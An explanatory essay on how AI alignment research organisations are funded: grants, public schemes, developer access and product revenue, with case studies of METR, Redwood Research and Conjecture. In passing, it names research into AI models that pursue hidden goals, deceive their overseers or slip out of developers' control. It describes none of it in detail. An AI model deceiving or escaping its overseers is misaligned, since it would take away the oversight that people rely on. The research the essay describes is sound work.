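# How alignment research organisations fund themselves, and whether doing so speeds up the AI race

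## Why is alignment research hard to pay for?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The large AI companies do some of it, and universities and small independent organisations do much of the rest. The independent organisations have to raise money for staff and computing every year, which they do through grants, software products, interpretability tools and services, and paid testing. Each source comes with its own conditions, and some may lead an organisation to do work that makes AI more powerful sooner. Organisations use these sources because the most obvious alternative, selling the research itself, mostly fails.

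### What the research produces

Alignment researchers produce theory, such as a definition of what it would mean for an AI system to deceive its overseers. They also run experiments, such as training a model to pursue a hidden goal and seeing whether colleagues who do not know the goal can find it. They write software tools, many of them for interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. They also design evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

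Capabilities research instead aims to extend what an AI system can do, whether or not it does it safely. A training method that makes a model better at mathematics with the same amount of computing is a clear example. The hidden-goal experiment is clearly alignment research, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is both. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model follow instructions more faithfully, which was the aim, and also makes it a much better product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this entanglement, and note that some safety measures may in turn require advanced capabilities to implement.

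### Why the market underpays

A published alignment result is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and its producer cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American government support for computing research, quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle, which loses nothing when someone lights another from it.

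Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost. But no company will pay $10 million alone for a $4 million benefit, and each does best if the other four pay and it uses the published method for free. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies, governments and research institutions all to free-ride in this way.

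An organisation that sells an alignment method instead of publishing it faces problems that Kenneth Arrow described for knowledge in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Any buyer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Careful buyers also want to know what the method is before paying for it, but once they know, they no longer need to buy it. Patents help only partly, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take it to their next employer. Arrow gives the example of discovering that a metal resists great heat. The discoverer might in principle charge everyone who builds with the metal. But a second inventor who hears of the finding and tests chemically related metals has also used it, and no workable patent law could make him pay for it.

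Basic research mostly serves that second kind of use, since its results are chiefly material for more research. Arrow therefore thought it "especially unlikely to be rewarded". Later researchers can only guess its value to them, so they will tend to offer too little, and a firm can profit from it only by keeping it from others, which slows everybody's research. Basic research is also risky, because nobody can predict from the money spent what a project will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' reasons to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but an alignment organisation of ten people with one line of research cannot.

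Even if nobody could copy an invention, its inventor might not collect its full value. In Arrow's model, an invention lowers the cost of making a product from *c* to *c′*, and the inventor charges manufacturers a royalty on every unit. If the saving is modest, the price stays at *c*, the royalty is *c* − *c′*, and the inventor collects the whole benefit. If the saving is drastic, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall below *c* so that more people buy, and buyers keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively took this as a sign of bias against major inventions. The model is about cheaper production, so it applies to alignment only where a method makes some product cheaper or, by extension, better. In those cases, it suggests that the discoverer of a major advance would collect a smaller share of its value than the discoverer of a minor one.

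Richard Nelson had made a related case in 1959. Basic research often proves useful in fields far from the one where it started, so a firm with a narrow range of products can seldom profit from what it finds, and the long wait for any return deters firms further. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his early work but admitted some mistakes. He had assumed that the law did not allow patents on basic science, but it often does. He still thought such patents harmful, because progress needs many people trying competing ideas. He had also partly believed that basic researchers give little thought to practical use, but most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields defined by practical problems. Alignment research looks like one of these fields, which may be why only parts of it find customers.

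Patents and trade secrets can keep rivals from copying a safety method, but they don't solve a second problem, which is that the harm alignment research is meant to prevent would fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. If a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and they may never have bought anything from the company that built the system. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* illustrates the effect on purchases with a noisy bakery. Everyone might prefer a town of quiet bakeries, but a bakery that spends nothing on reducing noise can charge less, and each shopper buys its cheaper bread because one loaf makes no difference to the noise. Similarly, an AI developer bears the cost of safety measures itself, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who pay it nothing.

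Companies may still do some alignment research. According to the National Research Council, economists claim that without public support there will be some basic research, though less than society would want. Firms pay for it to follow the latest science, pick up ideas and work out what their rivals are doing. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, adds that taking part in a research community may be the best way to keep up with it, and that basic research can advertise a firm's competence where a government is the only buyer. Such motives probably help to explain why large AI developers employ alignment researchers. These motives also favour results that the company can use soon, since commercial pressure tends to pull research money towards existing products.

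Nobody has a firm estimate of the shortfall. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a 2025 forum post, estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. It infers from an analysis by the economist Charles Jones that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, or $300 billion to $1.5 trillion. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would reduce the risk, and a field this small could not absorb such sums quickly. The estimate is better evidence that spending is too low than of how much should be spent.

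Markets can err in the opposite direction when speed is at stake. A six-month lead over competitors may be worth a great deal to a firm even when the public gains little from having the product six months sooner, and the National Research Council observes that firms then organise their research for speed and let costs rise. Among AI developers, this becomes a capabilities race, a competition to build more capable AI first, which can reward cutting back on safety. Developers are usually competing to build the next frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. A developer may want to spend three more months on testing and still release early, because a rival that skips the testing would overtake it. Many people founded alignment organisations to make this race less dangerous, so it matters to them whether their work, or how they fund it, speeds up the race.

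### What customers will buy

Some alignment work avoids both problems because whoever pays for it also gets the benefit. A bank that gives its customers an AI assistant wants to know whether the assistant invents account rules or leaks private data. A test of that assistant is of little use to other banks, so they have little to free-ride on, and the losses it prevents would have fallen on the bank that paid for it. The bank still cannot judge the findings before it has them. But Arrow pointed out that a research contract can resemble the sale of professional services, where the client pays for the seller's best judgement, and past performance helps to decide who gets the next contract.

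Software sellers can avoid free-riding in another way, by running a tool on their own servers and charging for access. Economists call such a tool a club good because many customers can use it at once and the owner can exclude anyone who does not pay.

In an essay for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes list safety products that a start-up could sell, such as interpretability tools for developers, red-teaming (hired attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), software that catches made-up answers, certification of models, and insurance whose terms depend on safety. They concede that markets price safety terribly, but they value revenue as a check because a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product, while a grant-funded group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers. Mawby is building an AI safety company, so he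 is not neutral, but the point about feedback is fair. A sale, though, shows only that the customer wanted the product, not that it protects anyone else, and the essay accepts that businesses will not currently pay for plenty of worthwhile work.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a research institute in Washington, expects customers' demand for safety and security to rise or fall depending on how AI firms try to make money. Foundational research, which addresses basic questions with no product in view, has no such customers.

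### Who pays, and what they want for it

An organisation can turn to five sorts of payer, whose expectations differ a good deal.

| Payer | What the money buys | What the payer typically wants in return |
|---|---|---|
| Donors (foundations and individuals) | Research that anyone may use | Reasons to believe that the work reduces risk; no repayment |
| Governments | Public knowledge, tests, standards, advice | Results that serve policy or national security, and an account of the spending |
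| AI developers | Tests, tools and research on their own models | A more dependable product, early warning of faults, credibility with regulators; often confidentiality |
| Ordinary companies that use AI | Finished software or a service | Fewer failures in their own business, at a price below the cost of those failures |
| Investors | A share of the organisation | A rise in the value of that share |

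Economic theory suggests that donors and governments should pay for alignment research. Arrow concluded that research would get the right amount of money only if the government or some other body not governed by profit and loss financed it, and he imagined a larger role for research institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy. He also saw problems with government funding. A public contract that reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee gives the researcher little reason to economise, and Arrow reports the view of his colleague Charles Hitch that governments are biased against risky projects. Philanthropic funding can be unstable because, as BlueDot notes, a few funders supply most of the money for AI safety, so an organisation can lose its income if one of them changes its mind.

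Tests of AI models are a particularly good candidate for public funding. A technical standard is worth little until many people use it, and a firm that designs one for a whole industry cannot recover the cost if it gives the standard away. The National Research Council makes this point about the threads of nuts and bolts and the diameter of optical fibre, and it seems to apply equally to a shared method of testing AI models.

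The last three rows of the table are commercial sources of money, which provide either revenue or investment. Revenue pays for something the organisation delivers. Once the customer has the test report or the month's subscription, neither side owes the other anything further, and whatever remains after costs can go to research. Investment buys part of the organisation, and the investor expects to sell that part later for much more. If a company sells a fifth of itself for $5 million, the whole is valued at $25 million, and an investor who hopes for a tenfold return needs it to become worth about $250 million. A testing business that steadily pays ten researchers' salaries would disappoint that investor, even though its founders would consider it a success.

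Investment is attractive because so much money is available. BlueDot puts venture capital in AI, money for young companies that might grow very fast, at about $190 billion in 2025. It mentions one AI start-up, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. But investors provide this money in the hope of fast growth, and these totals are little help in estimating how much an alignment organisation could raise without promising that growth.

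### What a small organisation spends

Salaries are usually the largest expense. The people who can do this research could also work for AI companies, which, unlike non-profits, can offer them shares on top of their pay.

Computing costs vary with the kind of work. A theorist needs little more than a laptop, while a team that studies the inside of models has to rent specialised processors, and a team that trains its own models needs many more.

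The third requirement is access to models. Organisations can run many evaluations through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, usually for a fee per use. Interpretability researchers also need to see the model's internal workings. They can download openly released models, but they need the developer's permission to study the others, and a larger budget does not by itself secure that permission.

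A hypothetical organisation with 15 staff, at an average of $200,000 each including taxes and benefits, would spend $3 million a year on people. Another $600,000 for computing and model access and $400,000 for premises, accounting and legal advice would bring its budget to $4 million, three quarters of it for staff. The roughly $100 million spent worldwide on AI safety in 2024 would have funded about 25 such organisations for a year. An organisation can cut very little of this spending when its income falls, because dismissing researchers cuts short their research, and basic research can take years to produce results that a funder could recognise.

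## How far can donations and public grants carry an alignment organisation?

Grants are the obvious source of funding for research that has no customers, and the amount available grew very fast in 2025 and 2026. An organisation can fund itself this way as long as a small number of donors stay rich and interested.

### From application to renewal

Small grants come quickly. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a donation platform's digest of funders, BlueDot, which also runs courses, gives grants of up to $20,000. The application form takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Its grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new organisations last six to twelve months and take about four weeks to decide. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on AI policy, offered mostly $100,000 to $2 million and promised a final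 decision within eight weeks.

Larger grants rarely begin with an application form. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the field's largest funder, mostly finds its grantees through its own research. One staff member investigates, and typically only one colleague has to approve the grant. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking describes approving $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. This speed probably favours people the grantmakers already know.

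The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks part-time recommenders to assess applications. It distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its main round for 2026 closed on 22 April and it published the results on 30 September, so applicants waited more than five months. For urgent cases, about 40 people can each approve faster grants from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a blogger and three-time SFF recommender, admits that there was no time to investigate every promising application seriously and that the assessments had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

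Open calls can be very competitive. One 2026 round hosted by Manifund drew 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects, or about $30,000 each on average.

An organisation can spend a general-support grant on any of its work, but it can spend a project grant only on that project. *Funders*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, includes both kinds. Coefficient gave Epoch $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, and earlier that year $2.74 million for a tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. Epoch could not use the tracker grant to cover a shortfall in its other staff's salaries.

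Some funders add further conditions. The Foresight Institute's 2026 call capped overheads (rent, accounting and similar shared costs) at 10% and required grantees to make all their work open source. The hypothetical 15-person organisation, which spends $400,000 of its $4 million budget on overheads, would only just meet the cap.

Large grants commonly run for two or three years, after which the organisation has to seek funding again. Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch in 2026 with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four years. The $22.7 million from October is almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first yearly instalment.

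Funders' plans can change before the money arrives. SFF lowered the published total of its 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks and withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was due to choose recipients for two AI safety funding calls in summer 2026 but had named none by November.

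### Where the money comes from

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its 2024 figure is larger than the estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide AI safety spending that year, perhaps because Coefficient counts more kinds of work and counts grants when it commits them.

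Some of this money goes to foundational research. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. That amount would fund the 15-person organisation for forty years.

As of 1 November 2026, the columns in Manifund's digest add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
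|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| SFF | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | 6% | $93M | 5% |

These are rough sums. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund, for global catastrophic risks. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants. The totals also include some money that doesn't go to AI; 86% of SFF's 2025 funding did, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The 2026 column is mostly plans and estimates. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54% in that column, but much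 of the fall comes from counting the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grantees by November. Without that foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and Tallinn provided the rest. Moskovitz is also one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works similarly to SFF.

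FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, also got most of the money it raised in 2025 from one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* credits the total to a diverse group of organisations, but a copy of Coefficient's grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $28.7 million for FAR.AI over three years, dated September 2025.

Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that, across all its causes, the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, more than double the amount the year before.

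### Losing a donor

The field lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Money from the exchange had funded the FTX Future Fund. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a forum post, puts the fund's grants to AI safety at roughly $32 million in six months. It adds that hundreds of millions of dollars in projected funding for AI safety and other long-term causes never arrived.

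When FTX failed, grantees still waiting for promised payments lost them. Those that had already been paid risked having to return the money, because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators reclaim some gifts made in the two years before the failure. Effective Ventures was a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. It agreed to pay the administrators about $27 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small research non-profit in California, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

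The post concludes that non-profits are fragile and that safety organisations should sell something instead. FTX's investment of about $500 million in the AI developer Anthropic gives this argument some support, because after FTX went bankrupt, Anthropic kept the money and the administrators sold the shares to other investors. But a young company that needs new investment every year or two can also lose its backers, and a non-profit can protect itself more directly by finding more donors and building a larger reserve.

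Suppose an organisation raises and spends $5 million a year and holds another $5 million in reserve. If a donor who provides 60% of its income leaves, its income falls to $2 million a year. To keep spending at the same rate, it must draw $3 million a year from the reserve, which would last 20 months.

The 20-month estimate is a favourable case. If $2 million of the reserve belongs to projects that have not started, only $3 million can fill the gap and the organisation has 12 months. If the donor went bankrupt and the administrators reclaimed the last year's $3 million, the remaining $2 million would last eight months. Immediately cutting annual spending by $1 million would stretch the original 20 months to 30, but the organisation would lose about five researchers.

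Twenty months is long enough for an organisation to wait for the result of an SFF round and, if refused, try elsewhere. But after a collapse like FTX's, many organisations are looking for replacement money at the same time.

A donor can also cut back or close without a scandal. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025. It announced its closure in August 2026, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work.

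### METR's accounts and its rules on money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. In its tax filing for 2024, the latest on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, METR reported revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and none came from selling services. About half the spending went to salaries. Without new income, METR's net assets of $5.4 million would have covered less than eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

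In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

METR has an unusually wide range of donors. Its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also lists pooled funds, individuals, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and foundations such as Packard, Pew and Schmidt Sciences. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

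METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also cannot take donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an earlier appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, said that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

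OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon do help METR in kind, and have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR calls the free tokens significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, but doesn't state their value in its public account of its funding. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, does give a figure in its *Financial Transparency*, which values the access it received from OpenAI in March 2026 at $120,000. With such a figure, an outsider can work out how much cash an organisation would need if the company withdrew its help.

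Access to a developer's internal systems can matter more than tokens. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave the six laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk staff. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers with lasting access inside a developer. METR can publish its assessments, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data.

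METR's refusal to take AI companies' money has not satisfied everyone. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, pointing out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more broadly that many evaluation groups share board members, former employers and donors from effective altruism. A ban on company money doesn't address friendships or shared beliefs, so these objections stand even if METR follows its rules perfectly.

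Thanks to donations, money is nonetheless no longer METR's main problem. In her earlier appeal, Barnes explained that fundraising limited recruitment because METR competes for staff with AI companies whose pay was rising steeply. By September 2026, after the $71 million, she said METR still struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Coefficient likewise sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

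Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, shows that an organisation can also grow large on one donor's money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, which has since said its new support is more than $70 million over two years. Redwood needs to spend less time raising money than a smaller group does, but it would be in far more trouble than METR if its main donor left.

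### Public money

Governments give less, and mostly to projects. The largest public scheme dedicated to alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million was available and that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round due that summer. If the first 60 projects shared all the money, each would receive about £450,000 on average.

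Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that individual grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing on top. The largest, about $1.3 million, would cover a third of a year's costs for the 15-person organisation. The scheme is open to abstract work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity.

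Public money makes up only part of the fund. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the institute selects.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body for ambitious research, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a 2026 funding call on the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents. Together they offered up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers teams about $1.5 million for one year of work on interpretability, control and related subjects. A university must lead the team, so an independent non-profit cannot lead a project.

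Public grants of this size can pay for a line of research or make an organisation less dependent on its main donor, but they would rarely keep a whole organisation open.

### Money that originates in AI companies

AI companies' contributions to the Alignment Project are small compared with the money that their shares may provide. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biological threats, cyber-attacks and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year therefore probably overstates what alignment researchers will get. Researchers cannot apply to the foundation for AI safety funding, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the programme.

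Anthropic's money reaches charity mainly through its people. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In an interview that Stan reports, Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient, said he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. His projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much will reach alignment research. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November.

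How much such money compromises a researcher depends on the work. A mathematician with a grant from the Alignment Project has little reason to please OpenAI, since the institute chooses the projects and a theorem about oversight seldom makes a particular company look bad. An organisation that takes OpenAI's money and publishes judgements on its models has more reason to please it, because an unfavourable judgement may lose OpenAI money. This is the argument for METR's ban, and it is weaker for an organisation that never assesses a company.

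The form of the gift also matters. An employee who has sold shares and given away the cash no longer gains from the company's success through those shares, while a foundation that still holds shares can give more when the company does well. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny.

To dispel any perception of a conflict of interest, Coefficient's main donors moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moskovitz had invested in 2021, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. The couple can no longer profit from it personally, but the sum available for their philanthropy still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Coefficient went further in October 2026. By default, it now donates the shares from its new investments in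 for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a stake.

Even donors who never interfere may give less if AI share prices fall. Chen asked several people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hit SFF, Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff at the same time. One respondent thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. That may be true for urgent work on the next frontier model, but a theory group halfway through a five-year project would still have to lay off its staff.

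METR's ban does not remove this exposure, since METR also receives money on SFF's recommendation. Astralis, which also funds METR, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, but it expected to provide only about 5% of the field's funding in 2026. A well-known organisation such as METR can turn down gifts from AI employees and still raise $71 million. A new, little-known group will lose more funding under the same rule as those employees become a larger share of potential donors.

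## Can a software product pay for alignment research?

Selling software would make an alignment organisation less dependent on a few donors. The organisation could spend the product's profits on research that has no customers, which economists call a cross-subsidy. AE Studio, an American software consultancy, built its business first and then used it to pay for alignment research. Conjecture, a London company, tried to build products and an alignment laboratory at the same time. It raised about $10 million, changed both its product and its research agenda, and began to close down after four years.

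### Conjecture's plan

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in April 2022. Many of its first staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and released them openly. Conjecture was a for-profit company, and its founders kept control of it. Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX.

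In the launch announcement, the founders named three things Conjecture might sell: access to useful models through an API, so that other companies' programmers could build on them; interpretability tools or services; or finished software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the seller's servers and is sold by subscription. They had not yet chosen, and they planned to begin with research and infrastructure.

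In a public question session that weekend, a reader asked why an alignment organisation needed products. The reader said that donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of work, and that profitable ones might speed up the capabilities race.

Conjecture answered that the existing funds were good at giving small and medium-sized grants, but it wanted around $10 million or more to start quickly. Few grant-makers would risk that much on an unproven team with unusual ideas. Grant-makers also attached more conditions than the investors did, which surprised some of the founders. Conjecture said it might well have chosen differently if it had thought powerful AI was further away and the investors had asked for more in return.

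A founder making the same comparison in 2026 might reach a different conclusion, because by then Coefficient Giving had approved a grant of that size in under two weeks.

Conjecture expected its products to take little away from its research. Its engineers would train and host language models for their own experiments. Separate teams would build products that used those models through an internal API, as an outside customer would, without needing the research engineers' help every day. The company planned to spend a few months on models and infrastructure, make several prototypes, and develop the ones that people used most. Conjecture said its investors cared more about progress than early profit.

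The founders also thought that a company could become profitable using existing AI capabilities. They believed these had so many untried uses that Conjecture could compete by testing product ideas quickly rather than by building stronger models than its rivals. Conjecture still wanted models close to the best available, partly to study properties that appear only in large models and partly to make better products, but it planned not to surpass the best.

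Conjecture saw products only as a means of paying for research. It said its strategy would change if donors gave it contracts worth $200 million a year for alignment work. No donor was likely to offer that much, which was more than Coefficient committed to the whole field even two years later. But Conjecture was planning on that scale, and within five years it wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to set up many research teams of three to ten people.

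### What happened to the company

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022 and grew from eight people in March of that year to at least 22 by mid-2023. If each person cost $200,000 a year, as in the hypothetical 15-person organisation, 22 people would cost $4.4 million a year before computing, and $10 million would last a little over two years. Conjecture also trained its own models, so it probably had less time than that to find customers or new investors.

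Eight months after it started, Conjecture (2022) published a retrospective concluding that most of its work had not made meaningful progress on alignment. It had built software for running and studying large language models that it thought was comparable to what many large industrial labs had. But it counted this software as preparation for research rather than progress.

Raising money had slowed Conjecture's research. The company had concentrated on the established funders of alignment work, and this took much longer than it expected and used up senior staff's time. It had also spent a few months making its research easier for those funders to follow. It concluded that it should have built products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital. By then it had started forming a product team, which would try many demonstrations on outside testers and sell products under a separate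 brand, Lemma Labs.

The timing was unlucky, because FTX had gone bankrupt less than two weeks before the retrospective and OpenAI released ChatGPT a week after it. From then on, anyone selling a new AI product had to show customers why it was better than a free chat assistant.

In early 2023, Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-transcription product meant for individual subscribers. That June, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of the company and estimated that about a third of its staff worked on products. They found Verbalize easy to use but apparently no more powerful than free alternatives such as Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech-recognition model. However, they knew of no detailed test, and the product was too new for anyone to judge its sales.

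The same critics reported that Conjecture had tried to raise a large new round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. The round largely failed, and Conjecture turned back to ordinary venture capital. The critics thought this shortage of money was the main reason the company grew more slowly in 2023.

Conjecture also changed its research agenda. It had worked largely on interpretability, trying to understand models whose reasoning may be nothing like a person's. From late 2022 it turned to what it called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems that have known limits and reason in humanlike steps that people can follow. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Their departure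 probably also ended any prospect of selling interpretability tools, one of the three options from 2022.

By August 2025, Conjecture was advertising a product called Tactics as the foundation of cognitive emulation. Customers would use it to build automated processes from AI components and could review every step. Conjecture was looking for partners and building custom systems for selected companies. Its product page listed no prices or customers. Built In's *Conjecture*, an undated entry in a jobs directory, lists 17 staff, but such entries are often out of date.

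Tactics combined the product and the research, which the 2022 plan had kept separate. If companies had paid well for processes they could check step by step, each sale would have helped develop Conjecture's main alignment idea. But custom systems are slow to sell and each new client needs more staff time, whereas a transcription service can add a thousand subscribers with little extra work.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. One company's failure cannot show that products never pay for alignment research. Conjecture had little experience of managing research, changed direction early, and was looking for money when one of the field's largest donors collapsed. But it had famous investors and able engineers, and still never seems to have had a product that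 could support its researchers.

### Competing without a frontier model

Critics argued in 2023 that Conjecture's plan had a commercial flaw. If Conjecture found a promising product and ran it on its own models, another company could copy the product and make a better version by renting a frontier model through OpenAI's API. To keep its customers, Conjecture would then have to join the race by training frontier models itself, or give a competitor revenue by renting them.

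The critics accepted that some products might avoid this problem because they are hard to build, something else keeps competitors out, or a weaker model is good enough. They did not think Verbalize was one of them, since companies such as Otter and Fireflies already sold similar services.

Conjecture could also have used an openly released model, as a transcription company can with Whisper. But a model that anyone can rent or download gives a company no advantage over competitors that use it too. The company needs some other advantage, such as knowledge of a particular industry, data that nobody else has, or software so closely connected to customers' own systems that they are reluctant to switch. Many ordinary software companies succeed this way, but it takes years and requires salespeople and product engineers more than alignment researchers.

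In the 2022 question session, Conjecture said it expected that keeping up with AI progress would be more than enough to build new products. This was plausible when few companies were building on language models, but it became harder to rely on as competition grew, because keeping up means replacing the model each time a rival's product improves.

Renting a model is probably the less harmful choice for a small company. A company with sales of $20 million a year might pay a frontier developer a few million dollars, which would make little difference to how fast that developer could work. The greater danger is to the small company itself, because its supplier can raise prices, withdraw access or release a competing product.

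Conjecture declined to answer the critics point by point. It called their assessment a hit piece, partly because it criticised outdated strategies. It also replied that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it, and that the critics had therefore misidentified the source of the danger. Conjecture may be right about who drives the race, and the critics thought Conjecture contributed far less to it than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the reply doesn't address the commercial problem that competitors can copy a product, whatever the large developers' motives are.

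The critics also expected investors to press for profit, because many of the investors had shown little interest in alignment. A commenter who had talked to Conjecture's staff disagreed, saying the investors he knew of had understood what they were backing, and that people who invest their own money often have motives besides profit. Ian Hogarth, who backed the company through the venture firm Plural, described alignment as a major unsolved challenge when he explained his investment. Investors like him may accept slower growth, but they still expect the company to find customers eventually.

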